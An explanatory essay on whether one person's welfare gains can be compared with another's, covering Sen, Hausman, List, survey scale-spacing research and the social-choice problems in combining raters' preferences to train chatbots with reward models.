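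Who should get the ticket depends on whether one of Ben's points is worth more than two of Ana's. If one of his points could be worth anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 of hers, his gain is worth between 1 and 3 of her points, which is less than her own gain, so the ticket should go to her. If the range is 0.5 to 3, his gain could be worth as much as 6 of her points, and the method gives no verdict. The method can therefore give a verdict against Nero but none between Ana and Ben, which matches how confident most people feel about the two cases.

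Sen's method still requires someone to choose the range. The Brahmin would include a rate of ten to one, and the method can't rule that out. But it makes the disagreement more precise, because we can work out how extreme an assumption must be to change a particular decision.

If an observer deals with the remaining doubt by averaging over the possible rates, as we did earlier with two readings of Ana's habits, the answer can depend on whose points are used. Suppose one of Ben's points is equally likely to be worth half of one of Ana's or four of them. In Ana's points, Ben's gain of 2 is worth either 1 or 8, which averages 4.5. This is more than her gain of 4, so Ben should have the ticket. In Ben's points, Ana's gain of 4 is worth either 8 or 1, which also averages 4.5. This is more than his gain of 2, so Ana should have it.

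The two calculations use the same probabilities, but each holds a different person's points fixed while the other's vary. Philosophers know this as a form of the two-envelope problem, after a puzzle about swapping envelopes of money. To average sensibly, the observer needs a common unit or a reason to hold one particular person's points fixed. Sen's method of looking for agreement across the whole range avoids this problem, because whether Ben's gain is larger than Ana's at a given rate doesn't depend on whose points we use.

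### Scoring everyone from 0 to 1

A simple way to get a common unit is to give everyone 0 for the worst thing that could happen to them and 1 for the best. Suppose Ana's original scale runs from 0 to 20 and Ben's from 0 to 5. The ticket then raises Ana from 0.1 to 0.3 and Ben from 0.6 to 1, so it should go to him. Multiplying all of Ben's original numbers by 3 changes his range to 0 to 15 but leaves his gain at 0.4.

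The result now depends on which possibilities we include. Suppose we add the possibility that Ben is tortured, which would be −15 on his original scale. His range becomes 20 points and his gain from the theatre falls to 0.1, so Ana should have the ticket, even though torturing Ben was never an option in this decision. We could always include the worst and best things that could ever happen to each person, but an evening at the theatre is such a small part of that range that a slight error about either end could reverse the answer.

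Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that anyone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences ought to accept this method. A person's preferences are satisfied as fully as possible when they get what they most prefer, so two people at the top of their rankings are equally satisfied. But the method is an implausible way to decide who is better off, because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst outcomes. Someone who cares mildly about everything gets the same range as someone with intense hopes and fears. Hausman took this as a reason to reject the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

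A desire theorist could answer that desires have strengths as well as an order, and that the passionate person has more at stake. That is plausible, but the theorist then has to compare the strength of one person's desires with another's, which the method was meant to avoid.

Hausman's argument also shows how much the sceptic's case depends on a theory of welfare. Jevons and Robbins assumed that we would have to compare feelings or satisfactions, which are hidden. On an objective list theory, we can find out whether Ana is healthier or knows more than Ben much as we find out which of them is taller. We would still have to decide how much health is worth compared with knowledge, which is hard, but not because other people's minds are hidden from us.

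Scoring from 0 to 1 makes more sense as a rule of fairness than as a measurement. It limits how much influence anyone can have on a decision, much as each citizen gets one vote whether or not she cares about the election. Someone who defends it this way no longer claims to know who would gain more.

### Whether there is anything to find out

The sceptics conflate two claims that Christian List separated in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2003). The first is that our evidence can't settle how Ana's gain compares with Ben's, and the second is that there is no fact about how they compare. List drew a parallel with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument about translation. A linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past might translate it as "rabbit" or as "a collection of rabbit parts". If he adjusts the rest of his dictionary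 to match, either translation fits everything the speakers do.

List argued that comparisons of utility are in the same position. Even on generous assumptions about what counts as evidence, more than one exchange rate between Ana's utility and Ben's fits all of it. This supports the claim that evidence can't settle which rate is correct. The claim that there is no correct rate needs a further assumption, that nothing beyond the evidence could make one correct. A strict behaviourist will accept this assumption, but someone who believes that Ben has feelings probably shouldn't. If the play gives Ben an experience of some intensity, it is odd to say that this intensity has no relation at all to the intensity of Ana's.

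When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. If we may do that here, the simplest assumption is that people who are alike in other ways also feel alike, which is Harsanyi's principle again. We couldn't use simplicity to determine whether Ana likes what she does, but it is more useful for exchange rates, because anyone who claims that Ben feels three times as much has to explain why the number is 3 and what about him accounts for it. Even so, simplicity is only a reason to prefer the equal rate and isn't evidence that the rate is true.

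### Other minds and other times

Many people answer the sceptic by saying that his doubts would spread to everything about other people. If we can't find out how much Ben enjoys a play because we can't see into his mind, then we can't find out whether he enjoys anything, and nobody really doubts that he does. Robbins was vulnerable to this reply because he thought we could find out what someone prefers by asking him, which assumes that the person has a mind and that his words express what is in it.

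The sceptic can reply that it takes more evidence to know how strong someone's feelings are than to know that he has them. When Ben burns his hand and screams, the best explanation is that he is in pain. But the scream could equally come from a stoical man in strong pain or a sensitive man in milder pain. So we can be sure that Ben has feelings without knowing their strength to within a factor of three.

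That reply is fair for a factor of three but not for a factor of a million. We believe that Ben feels pain because his body and behaviour are like ours, and this likeness also suggests that a burn hurts him roughly as much as it would hurt us. Anyone who accepts the likeness as evidence that he feels pain needs a reason to reject it entirely as evidence of how much he feels. Donald Davidson argued in 1986 that we already use our own values as a common standard when we work out what another person wants. The argument from other minds therefore supports Ng's comparison between boiling water and a harmless ant, others like it, and Sen's judgement about Nero, but it can't settle who should have a theatre ticket.

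Another reply is that the sceptic's argument also applies to one person at two times. Suppose Ana has saved enough for one long trip, which she can take at 30 or at 60, and she wants to go when she will enjoy it more. Jevons's thousandfold difference could exist between Ana at 30 and Ana at 60. If she felt everything a thousand times more strongly at 60, she would still make the same choices at that age, and nobody watching her could discover the difference.

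Her current preferences about when to travel don't solve the problem. They show how much she cares at 30 about each trip, just as her willingness to give Ben the ticket shows how much she cares about him. She might choose to travel at 30 because she will enjoy it more then, or because 60 seems too far away to matter.

At 60, Ana can remember what travelling was like at 30, but neither she nor Ben can remember being the other, so she has a kind of evidence about her own past feelings that is missing when we compare two people. Her memory may have faded or become more pleasant over the years. If we still accept it as rough evidence of a feeling that nobody can now observe, we have given up the standard of proof that Robbins demanded for comparisons between people.

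Rothbard could have accepted the consequence, since he already denied that choices at different times reveal a single ranking, but Jevons could not. In *The Theory of Political Economy*, he drew a person's pleasure as a row of rectangles, one for each minute, with height showing intensity, and added their areas to get the total. He assumed without argument that pleasure in the morning and pleasure in the evening could be measured on the same scale. Anyone who tells a friend to save for old age, or to put up with a painful treatment now for better years later, makes the same assumption over a much longer period.

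## Comparing people by their own reports of happiness

Researchers usually compare people's happiness by asking them about it. A common question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer with a number from 0 to 10. Economists have studied such answers for over fifty years, and the British Treasury's 2021 guidance on evaluating policies uses them. If Ana answers 6 and Ben answers 7, Ben may not be more satisfied than Ana.

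### From a feeling to a number

To answer the question, Ana judges how satisfied she is overall and chooses the number that seems to fit. Economists call the rule that links her satisfaction to her answer a reporting function. Researchers see only the answers, so to compare average answers they have to make two assumptions about the rule. First, they assume that the steps are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is the same increase in satisfaction as going from 8 to 9. Second, they assume that everyone uses the same rule, so that Ana's 6 stands for the same satisfaction as Ben's 6.

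Unequal steps between answers can change a comparison even if everyone uses the same rule. Suppose two groups of people rate their lives from 1 to 3. Half of the first group answer 1 and half answer 3. Everyone in the second group answers 2.

| What the top answer really stands for | First group's average | Second group's average | Happier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.75 | 2 | Second |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
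| 5 | 3 | 2 | First |

The order of the answers is the same in every row, so someone who treats the scale as ordinal has no reason to prefer one row to another.

### How findings can reverse

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, asked when survey answers show which of two groups is happier on average, without assuming anything about the spacing between answers. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can have chosen the lowest, and nobody in the other group can have chosen the highest. The share of the happier group choosing the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group choosing the middle one. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, and none met the conditions.

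Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. The group with the higher average then stays ahead however we stretch the scale, but only if happiness varies by exactly the same amount in both groups. Bond and Lang rejected equal variation in every case they could test. When happiness varies more in one group, stretching the top of the scale enough will put that group ahead, and stretching the bottom enough will put it behind.

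Some findings are much easier to reverse than others. Bond and Lang compared the distributions of happiness needed to reverse each finding with the distribution of American incomes, which is so lopsided that 74% of people have below-average incomes.

| Finding | End of the scale to stretch | How lopsided happiness would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than single men | Top | Less than American incomes |
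| Families who moved out of poor areas are happier | Top | Slightly less than American incomes |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | Top | Far more than American wealth |
| Married women are happier than single women | Bottom | Over 99% of married women would be above their average |

Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that disabled people are less happy on average under a wide range of assumed spacings between the points on the happiness scale. Rankings of countries depend much more on the spacing. In a survey of 59 countries, Nigeria came first when Bond and Lang stretched the top of the scale and last when they stretched the bottom.

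The finding about families who moved comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that used a lottery to offer vouchers to families in public housing so they could rent in areas with little poverty. Of those who moved, 26% said they were "very happy" and 17% "not too happy", compared with 24% and 29% of similar families without a voucher. Because the movers chose the top answer more often and the bottom answer less often, their average score is higher whatever numbers we assign to the three answers, as long as happier answers get higher numbers.

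This finding reverses only if the "very happy" people who stayed were much happier than the "very happy" people who moved. Bond and Lang suggest that a few people may have been extremely happy in their old neighbourhoods and unable to replace what they had there. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that these studies can't measure differences in intensity between people who give the same answer.

### How unequal the steps are

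In 2004, Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Paul Frijters found that treating the steps between answers as equal gives much the same results as methods that supposedly use only the order of the answers. Many economists thought this settled the question of spacing, but Fabian et al. (2024) explain why the agreement proves little. The order-based methods usually assume that satisfaction follows a bell curve, which amounts to assuming equal steps if people's answers follow one too.

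Some economists suggest comparing medians instead of averages, because the person in the middle of a group stays in the middle however we stretch the scale. But a government needs the average to know whether a policy raised total satisfaction, and the median can stay the same while the least happy people become much worse off.

Another reply is that spacings that reverse a finding may be possible but implausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this with a measure of unequal spacing, *C*, which is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. With only two steps, *C* is the difference between their sizes divided by their sum. If the top answer in our example stands for 5, the steps are 1 and 3, so *C* is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If it stands for 2.5, *C* is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33. For longer scales, *C* is the standard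 deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value.

In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then had them move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Among the 883 who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average *C* was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps between numbers to be equal, and few had a *C* above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

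The steps therefore seem to be unequal, but less so than in either alternative in our example. A *C* of 0.2 would still break the tie between the two groups, as any inequality would, but clear differences are harder to reverse. If one person in five in the second group answered 1 instead of 2, that group's average would be 1.8. It would then be happier than the first group only if the top answer stood for less than 2.6, which requires a *C* above 0.25.

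Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated the results of 73 papers that leading economics journals published between 2010 and 2025. The papers contained 28,522 estimates of how reported well-being is related to factors such as income or a policy. The table counts an estimate if at least one spacing would change it. "Significant" means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

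| Change in the result | Any spacing that keeps the order | *C* of no more than about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate changes direction (all estimates) | 60% | 25% |
| A significant main result stops being significant | 24% | 15% |
| A main result that was not significant becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The 25% makes the research look less reliable than it is, because 81% of the estimates are for background variables and do not appear in the papers. Among significant main results, almost none changed direction at plausible values of *C*. But borderline results, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, could lose significance under a plausible spacing in about 85% of cases.

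The relative size of effects is less certain than their direction. In data from 1.2 million American survey responses, no spacing of the steps on the answer scale could reverse the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied than others. But the extra income needed to make up for unemployment, for someone on the median income of $54,000, depends on the spacing. It is about $226,000 a year with equal steps, and could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000 with a *C* of up to 0.2. Even these figures depend on the survey correctly measuring how unemployment and income affect satisfaction.

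Bond and Lang found the same problem when they compared unemployment with inflation. Assuming that happiness followed a bell curve, they found that one percentage point of unemployment reduced happiness as much as 1.7 points of inflation. Slightly stretching the top of the scale lowered this figure to 1, and slightly stretching the bottom raised it to 2.1. They point out that stretching the bottom has the same effect as giving more weight to the least happy people, so choosing how to space the scale can work like a value judgement.

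Economists who use other surveys face the same difficulty. In the five most prestigious economics journals, 41% of estimates about well-being would reverse direction under some spacing of the answers, compared with 58% for trust and 56% for attitudes to risk. So an economist who accepts surveys of trust can't reject surveys of happiness just because the steps between answers may be unequal.

The slider survey shows how people translate numbers into distances on a line. Even with a larger sample, we would still have to assume that equal distances stand for equal differences in satisfaction.

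### Whether answers predict actions

People's answers to questionnaires, which Rothbard distrusted, may still help predict what they will do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's ratings of their feelings with what they did later, using about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people. According to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, the data covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in Britain and 20 in Australia.

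People who gave low ratings were later more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and to go to hospital. A single rating predicted these events better than a set of social and economic facts about the person. This should matter to a follower of Rothbard, because people's answers contain information about the preferences they will later demonstrate. Kaiser cautioned that nobody knows whether the results hold in poorer countries, or whether they differ between men and women.

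Kaiser and Oswald also found that the chance of leaving rose by roughly the same amount with each step down the scale. This supports the view that the steps are equally spaced, if equal increases in dissatisfaction make people equally more likely to leave. But if people put up with a lot of dissatisfaction before they think of leaving, and then leave quickly, unequal steps could produce the same pattern.

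The results don't show that two people who both answer 4 are equally dissatisfied. Ben could feel everything more strongly than Ana, as in Jevons's thousandfold difference, and still resign at the same rating.

### Correcting for how people use the scale

People differ in how they use rating scales. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few prominent numbers, and that this habit is related to their education and, to a lesser extent, their income. He argues that it has led researchers to underestimate how much education and income add to people's satisfaction.

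Standards can also change with a person's circumstances. Bond and Lang found evidence that people need less to call themselves highly satisfied in years when they are disabled, although their test assumes that satisfaction follows a bell curve. If people do need less, some of what looks like adaptation to disability is a change in how they answer. When a survey offers only three answers, researchers can't test whether standards differ, and can't tell whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

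One way to measure differences in how people use a rating scale is to ask everyone to rate the same thing. Researchers have often used short descriptions of imaginary people, but someone reading about a lonely widower may imagine details from her own life. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore also used pictures, asking people, for example, to rate how dark a circle was from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circle, so differences between their answers should mainly reflect how they use the scale.

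The researchers put 18 of these "calibration questions" to 3,358 people on MTurk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They found that two numbers describe a person's use of the scale fairly well: how high or low the answers tend to be, and how widely they are spread.

Suppose the average person rates three circles at 30, 50 and 70, while Ben rates them at 50, 60 and 70. For each circle, Ben's answer is 35 plus half the average person's answer. If he rates his satisfaction with life at 65, this corresponds to (65 − 35)/0.5 = 60 on the average person's scale. Ana uses the scale as the average person does and rates her life at 62. The correction therefore puts Ana's rating above Ben's, although his original rating was higher.

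That result is fragile, because the correction doubles any random error in Ben's answer. If he had moved the slider to 67 instead of 65, his corrected score would have been 64, putting him ahead of Ana again. His ratings of the circles contain errors too. Benjamin and colleagues found that with a realistic number of calibration questions, corrected scores for individuals are noisy and biased. So they estimate facts about groups, such as averages and how much people's satisfaction varies.

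The correction barely changed how life satisfaction was related to demographic characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. People differed less in how they used the scale around typical answers about life satisfaction than around typical answers about anxiety. The largest change was in the inequality of well-being, where the variance between people fell by more than half after the researchers allowed for random error and differences in scale use.

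The correction is incomplete, because only about three fifths of the differences in scale use carried across questions on different subjects. Someone may rate circles like everyone else but be unusually reluctant to call his life good. The sample was also not representative of Americans. In 2025, Kaiser reviewed the paper for The Unjournal's *Evaluation package* and called it a major methodological innovation, but thought the method needed testing on more diverse and reliable samples.

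### What remains of the Austrian objection

Comparisons between large groups formed by lottery are the most reliable, because the groups contain similar proportions of people who give generous answers and of people who feel things strongly. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that the direction of an estimate was harder to reverse when the estimate came from an experiment or a sudden change in policy, even among estimates of similar statistical strength. But a lottery doesn't help if the policy itself changes how people answer. For example, families who move to a richer area may start comparing themselves with their new neighbours and judge their own lives more strictly.

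Comparisons between groups that differ in other ways, such as employed and unemployed people, need more support. They are reasonably secure if the difference is large, no plausible spacing between the answer options reverses it, and calibration questions show that the groups use the scale similarly. Country rankings don't yet meet these conditions. Bond and Lang found strong evidence that people in different countries have different standards for calling themselves "very happy", and translation may add to the problem.

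All these comparisons assume that people who use the scale alike and give the same answer feel the same amount, which no survey can test. Suppose again that Ben feels everything three times as strongly as Ana. He sees the same circles as she does and gives the same answers to the calibration questions, so there is nothing to correct. If both then rate their lives at 62, his 62 stands for stronger feelings than hers. Asking him how strongly he feels things wouldn't help, because he could only compare his feelings with one another.

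This is close to the equal capacity for satisfaction that Robbins asked economists to assume openly. To compare groups, we need only a weaker assumption, for example that unemployed people as a group don't feel things much more or less strongly than employed people. If a lottery decides who is subject to a policy, we can find the direction of its effect without even that assumption, unless the people who feel things most strongly also react differently to the policy.

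Rothbard would reject the weaker version too, and surveys can't refute his view that there are no amounts of satisfaction to compare. But someone who accepts that feelings have amounts, and doubts only that we can learn about them, has to explain why unemployed people report less satisfaction however the points on the scale are spaced, if they aren't less satisfied.

The effect of a theatre ticket is harder to measure with surveys than the effect of unemployment. One evening out would probably change Ana's or Ben's life satisfaction by much less than one step on the scale, and the random error in either person's answer could easily be larger than that change.

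## Combining many people's judgements when training AI

Surveys can ask people to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10, but developers who train chatbots usually ask raters only which of two answers is better. They then combine many of these choices into one scoring rule. When raters disagree, the rule has to give some preferences more weight than others, much as the assistant had to choose between Ana and Ben for the ticket.

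### From raters' choices to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on this problem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages.

1. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt. Raters look at two answers at a time and choose the one they prefer.
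2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the answers raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second stage needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry rule, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

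P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1. A rater chooses A 73% of the time if A scores 1 point more than B, and 99.3% of the time if A scores 5 points more. In training, developers use the rule in reverse to find the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

Every rater's choices go into the same set of scores, so the method treats raters as if they all shared one opinion and disagreed only by mistake. This is reasonable when some raters have overlooked an arithmetic error, but less so when they want different things.

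### Where the comparison between people enters

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she is tired but has been meaning to practise the guitar. Answer A suggests an evening of videos and answer B encourages her to practise. Of a hundred raters, sixty prefer A by 1 unit and forty prefer B by 5 units, on a scale we assume they share. B has the larger total gain, at 40 × 5 = 200 units compared with 60 × 1 = 60 for A.

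If all the raters choose without error, A wins by 60 to 40. If each follows the Bradley-Terry rule, the 60 who prefer A choose it 73% of the time, and the 40 who prefer B choose A 0.7% of the time. A's overall share is then 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 44%, so B wins.

Now suppose the forty prefer B by only 1 unit but choose five times as consistently, so their β is 5. Since 5 × 1 = 1 × 5, they make the same choices as before. But A now gives the larger total gain, 60 units to 40.

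| Raters | Share choosing A | Scores the reward model learns | Larger summed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty care five times as much, nobody makes errors | 60% | A ahead by 0.41 | B, by 140 |
| Forty care five times as much, everyone follows the Bradley-Terry rule | 44% | B ahead by 0.24 | B, by 140 |
| Forty care no more than the others but are five times as consistent | 44% | B ahead by 0.24 | A, by 20 |

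Pooling the choices therefore treats consistency as a measure of how much raters care, on the same scale for everyone. A rater may choose consistently because he cares a great deal, because he is careful, or because the difference is obvious. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to the same answer with it. Nearly everyone will also prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choices are equally one-sided, although the medical error matters far more.

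The consistency of a rater's choices is a poor unit for measuring how much they care, even if every rater has the same β. A rater who prefers A by 1 chooses it 23 percentage points more often than chance, while one who prefers B by 5 chooses it 49 points more often. The second rater cares five times as much but has only about twice the influence. If seventy raters preferred A by 1 and thirty preferred B by 5, A would win 51% of the choices, even though the total gain would be 150 from B and 70 from A.

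Developers could try to correct for this by asking each rater the same question many times and estimating that rater's gap separately. But they would learn only β multiplied by the gap, so they still couldn't tell a rater who cares more from one who is more consistent, which is the same problem as having no exchange rate between Ana's scale and Ben's.

The last stage of training can turn a narrow majority among raters into a lopsided one in the chatbot's answers. Suppose the language model originally gave A and B equally often, and developers set the penalty so that each point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by *e*, or about 2.7. The reward model scores B 0.24 points higher than A, so the chatbot gives B 56% of the time, which matches the raters. If the penalty is one tenth as large, the chatbot gives B 91% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe research on "preference collapse",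 in which training amplifies majority views and makes a model's answers less varied.

### Which answer the pooled scores put first

With more than two answers, the winner also depends on which other answers the raters see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule which here scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

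Suppose we add answer C, a clumsier version of B, and nobody makes errors. The sixty rank the answers A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to the other two answers | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (over B), 60% (over C) | 60% |
| B | 40% (over A), 100% (over C) | 70% |
| C | 40% (over A), 0% (over B) | 20% |

B now wins, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The rule therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies this and other conditions to the training of AI systems.

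Language models often produce near-copies like C, so the number of ways a model phrases an answer can change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers have to decide what counts as close.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretend to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%. A then wins with 60%, as they wanted.

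Borda count tends to favor answers that many people find acceptable and to give too little weight to strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students about applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If developers train the chatbot on its users' choices, it will mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

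The researchers found one case in which the pooled scores do rank answers by average utility. In this case, raters' departures from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent from one answer to the next. This might hold if raters differ only through random mistakes, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions differ much more about one kind of answer than about others. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

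Their own method at least helps developers find such disagreements. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of choice scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, that share fell to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell only from 68% to 66%.

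The test covered only how the reward models scored existing answers, not how a chatbot trained using those models would behave. If the scores stand for different people's welfare, judging an answer by its lowest scores also resembles the rule about the worst-off person, so it too requires welfare levels that can be compared between people.

### When everyone agrees

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the usual training method can violate the Pareto principle, even though the principle requires no comparison between people. Their reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, such as length or accuracy, using the same weights for every answer, so it can't set each answer's score independently. Real reward models need some restriction of this kind to score answers that nobody has rated.

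In an invented example, a hundred raters all value accuracy. Seventy-five also like long answers, and the other twenty-five dislike them. Every rater compares every pair of answers without error.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Rank for the 75 | Rank for the 25 | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1.01 | 1st | 3rd | 1.414 |
| Q | 2 | 1.00 | 2nd | 4th | 1.416 |
| R | 1 | 1.00 | 3rd | 2nd | 0.60 |
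| S | 0 | 0 | 4th | 1st | 0 |

All hundred raters prefer P to Q because P is slightly more accurate and isn't longer than Q. But the weights that best fit their choices under the Bradley-Terry rule are about 0.81 for length and −0.21 for accuracy, so Q scores higher.

This happens because Q wins 75% of the choices against R and 75% against S, so under the Bradley-Terry rule it should lead each of them by the same amount. But Q's lead over S in length is twice its lead over R. A negative weight on accuracy brings Q's two leads in score closer together, which improves the overall fit by more than the mistake about P and Q worsens it.

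Ge and colleagues proved that a broad family of training methods, including Bradley-Terry, can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. These methods can also fail to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when the model could produce one. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that avoids both failures. They also showed that a rule limited to rankings the model can produce can't always respect unanimity if it uses only which answer the majority prefers in each pair.

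The theorem shows that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Raters seldom agree completely, and developers usually train a reward model's features along with its weights. Halpern and colleagues call the version with fixed features a convenient special case, though they cite a proof that the failure extends to some richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a new algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model on artificial and real data. Its designers have not yet extended it to non-linear models or made it efficient for large numbers of answers.

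### How much average utility the method can lose

If comparisons can't reveal which answer is best for raters on average, we may still want to know how bad the chosen answer can be. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this by dividing the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility that the training method achieves. They call the worst possible value of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

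To make averages meaningful, Gölz and colleagues assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale, and that all users follow the Bradley-Terry rule with the same β. They also assume unlimited data. The table shows their formulas for three values of β when developers don't limit how much training can change the language model.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee with one choice per user | Upper limit on the standard method's distortion |
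|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

For large β, the lowest distortion that can be guaranteed is about β/2. The standard method's distortion is at least about β and grows no faster than β². In Gölz and colleagues' setting, direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as the standard method.

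Some loss is unavoidable because a small group's strong preferences may not show up in the data. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. One user in twenty values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at about 0.02. On average, users value A at 0.05 and each other answer at about 0.02, so A is 2.5 times as good. But every answer, including A, wins half of its comparisons, so with one choice from each user, no method can find A except by luck.

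A ratio can make such a loss look worse than it is, since the difference here is only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distortion also describes the worst case, not what happens to typical users.

The standard method can do much worse when developers limit how far training moves the language model, as they normally do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and may have no upper limit if developers don't choose the two answers in each pair independently. In the example that shows exponential growth, nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the language model can hardly ever give. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two other answers, which the language model can give, in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the method can do if raters compare the same kinds of answers that the language model produces.

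An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head votes, without giving the answers scores. For Ana, Ben and Carla, whose majority preferences formed a cycle, it would choose the theatre, the cinema and the concert with a probability of one third each. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method achieves the lowest distortion in the table, and keeps that guarantee when developers limit how far training can change the language model.

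The guarantee depends on everyone having the same β, so it doesn't cover the forty consistent raters in the guitar example, whose choices look just like those of people who care five times as much.

### What each remedy assumes about people

Researchers have proposed several ways to treat disagreement as more than error. We can compare them using the sixty raters who prefer A by 1 and the forty who prefer B by 5, assuming none of them make errors.

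| Method | Result | Comparison between raters |
|---|---|---|
| A personal reward model for each rater | A for the sixty, B for the forty | None, as long as each answer affects only one person |
| A set of reward models | 60% of the weight on models that prefer A, 40% on models that prefer B | None until someone has to choose a single answer |
| Majority vote or Nash learning | A | None, because each rater counts once |
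| A randomly chosen rater decides | A with a probability of 60%, B with 40% | None |
| Adding up the amounts raters would pay | B, if payments match the gaps | A dollar is worth the same to everyone |
| Adding up utilities with stated weights | Depends on the weights | The weights and each person's scale set the exchange rate |

Training a personal model for each user avoids the comparison most completely, because a chatbot can then suggest watching videos to one user and playing the guitar to another. But few users supply enough choices to train a model from scratch. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each person's preferences as a different mixture of a few common components, and estimate the mixture from a handful of that person's choices. Personal models don't help when one decision affects many people, such as choosing a rule for allocating donated kidneys.

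A small set of reward models can preserve disagreement among raters without identifying individual raters. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues trained such a set so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of models that rank one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. They proved that a fairly small set can come close to this match, although finding a perfect one is computationally hard. In their experiments, the sets matched raters' disagreements better than the best possible single reward model.

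Developers can't tell from the set which groups of people exist. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and evenly between D and E, two answers to another question. Everyone who prefers A might also prefer D, or they might all prefer E, and the shares would be the same. Developers can still use the set to show people several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request. If 40% of raters prefer B, picking at random gives B 40% of the time. Like a lottery, this is fair in that each rater's preference has an equal chance, however strongly they hold it.

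Voting rules also ignore how much people care, but only if the votes reflect each rater's actual ranking. When the sixty follow the Bradley-Terry rule, they choose against their own preference 27% of the time, so they lose even a simple majority vote, 44% to 56%. To count each rater once, developers would first have to find out each rater's ranking, for example by repeating questions, and then count the rankings instead of the individual choices.

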